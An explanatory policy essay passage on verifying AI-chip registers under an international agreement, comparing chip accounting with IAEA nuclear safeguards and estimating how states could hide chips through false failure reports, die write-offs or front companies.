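If inspectors know the starting stock, count every new chip at the factory and watch every destruction, the register should contain the starting stock plus the new chips, minus those destroyed. Checks in data centres can then confirm that the registered chips are still there. But if any of the three numbers is wrong by 50,000, there could be 50,000 chips missing from the register, and no sample drawn from it would include them.

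Undeclared sites have been the weak point of nuclear inspection too. Baker found no state that had tried to divert a significant quantity of material from a facility under the IAEA's comprehensive safeguards, although Iraq and Yugoslavia had planned to. The IAEA has investigated secret nuclear facilities in four states. It learned of those in Syria, North Korea and Iran mainly from intelligence agencies. In Iraq, it had special powers after the Gulf War.

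This record doesn't prove that checks on declared material deterred anyone, but a state that could build a secret facility would have little reason to steal from one that inspectors were watching. Baker and colleagues similarly expect anyone cheating on an AI agreement to target its weakest part. A very accurate register might therefore lead a government to obtain chips that were never on it. Inspectors would depend on whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence agencies to find those chips.

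### Old, broken and resold chips

The biggest gap is the stock of chips already in use when the register begins. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart knew of no central tracking of these chips, which number in the millions. If inspectors found 95 per cent of 14 million chips, 700,000 would be missing from the register, and even if they found 99 per cent, 140,000 would be missing.

Baker and colleagues think inspectors could verify the owners and locations of many existing chips. Sales records would help, but they name the first buyer, who may have been a front for someone else. Chip factories leave nothing like North Korea's nuclear waste, whose isotopes the IAEA could compare with the country's declaration of past production. Inspectors would therefore have to rely on production logs and purchase records, which the factory's owner or government could alter.

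Governments could narrow this gap by starting records before there is an agreement. Scher and Thiergart recommended in 2024 that governments closely track resales of H100s. They also suggested tax incentives for universities and small companies to keep their chips in large data centres. The owners could still use their chips, and inspectors would have fewer places to visit.

Broken chips are another gap. If 10 per cent of 14 million chips failed each year, their owners would report 1.4 million failures. If one report in twenty were false, 70,000 working chips would leave the register annually. Baker's scheme would have inspectors watch broken chips being destroyed, but a broken chip can't sign a challenge or run a fingerprinting test, so an inspector might know that a chip was an H100 without knowing which one.

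This would matter less if every H100 were on the register, because an owner who handed over a dead H100 in place of a working one would leave the dead chip's own entry without a chip. But if there are old, unregistered H100s, the owner can use one of those.

The register also has to record every resale, including sales of a single server. Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement might exempt people with small quantities of chips, which would spare universities and small firms a lot of paperwork. But if the exemption covered anyone with fewer than 100 chips, about 1,000 front companies could hold 100,000 between them. Inspectors would have to look for groups of small buyers with the same owner or delivery address.

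### Whether chips are easier to account for than plutonium

The best argument for this approach is that chips come in whole units. In a plant that separates plutonium from used fuel, the material flows through pipes as a solution and later becomes powder, so inspectors have to measure it, with some error. Suppose a plant handles 5,000 kilograms a year and measures it to within 0.5 per cent. The uncertainty is 25 kilograms, enough for six of the 4-kilogram cores in the model warheads that Fetter and colleagues devised. If 25 kilograms seem to be missing, the cause could be theft or measurement error. Chips in a data centre can be counted one by one, so a shortfall of even one in 10,000 cannot be put down to measurement error or to material stuck in a pipe.

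Inspectors would also have fewer sites to watch. There are fewer than 20 chip factories, while Baker puts the number of nuclear facilities under IAEA safeguards at about 700. A small team could be stationed permanently at every chip factory if the governments concerned allowed it.

Both advantages are smaller than they first appear. Much nuclear material also comes in units that inspectors can count, such as fuel rods and sealed containers, so chips have an advantage mainly over loose material. Chip factories also have a measurement problem. They produce silicon discs called wafers, each with room for about 60 dies the size of a large accelerator's. Some dies are defective, and nobody knows how many work until they are tested, often at another site.

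Suppose a factory makes 100,000 wafers with 6 million dies, of which 70 per cent work. If the manufacturer reports 68 per cent, it can write off 120,000 working dies as scrap. To prevent this, inspectors would have to follow the dies through testing and packaging and count the rejects. They could also monitor supplies of high-bandwidth memory, since the hidden dies would need it to become accelerators. Scher and Thiergart rate custody records along the supply chain as only moderately feasible and expect them to take one to three years, longer than a registry or cameras in data centres would take.

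Another apparent advantage, that a violation takes many chips, shrinks as algorithms improve. Losing 1,000 accelerators would hardly matter if a forbidden training run needed 100,000. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that better algorithms reduce the computing power needed for a given capability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a run that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 11,000 in two years, and inspectors of 14 million chips would have to make about 3,800 checks instead of 420. The 140,000 chips left over from an almost complete search would be enough for a dozen such runs.

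Counting chips is therefore probably easier than measuring loose plutonium, provided the count starts at the factory and never stops. If inspectors lose track of nuclear material, they can still use radiation detectors at close range and take swipe samples inside a suspicious building. To find a missing chip, they would have to start with tips, purchase records and electricity bills.
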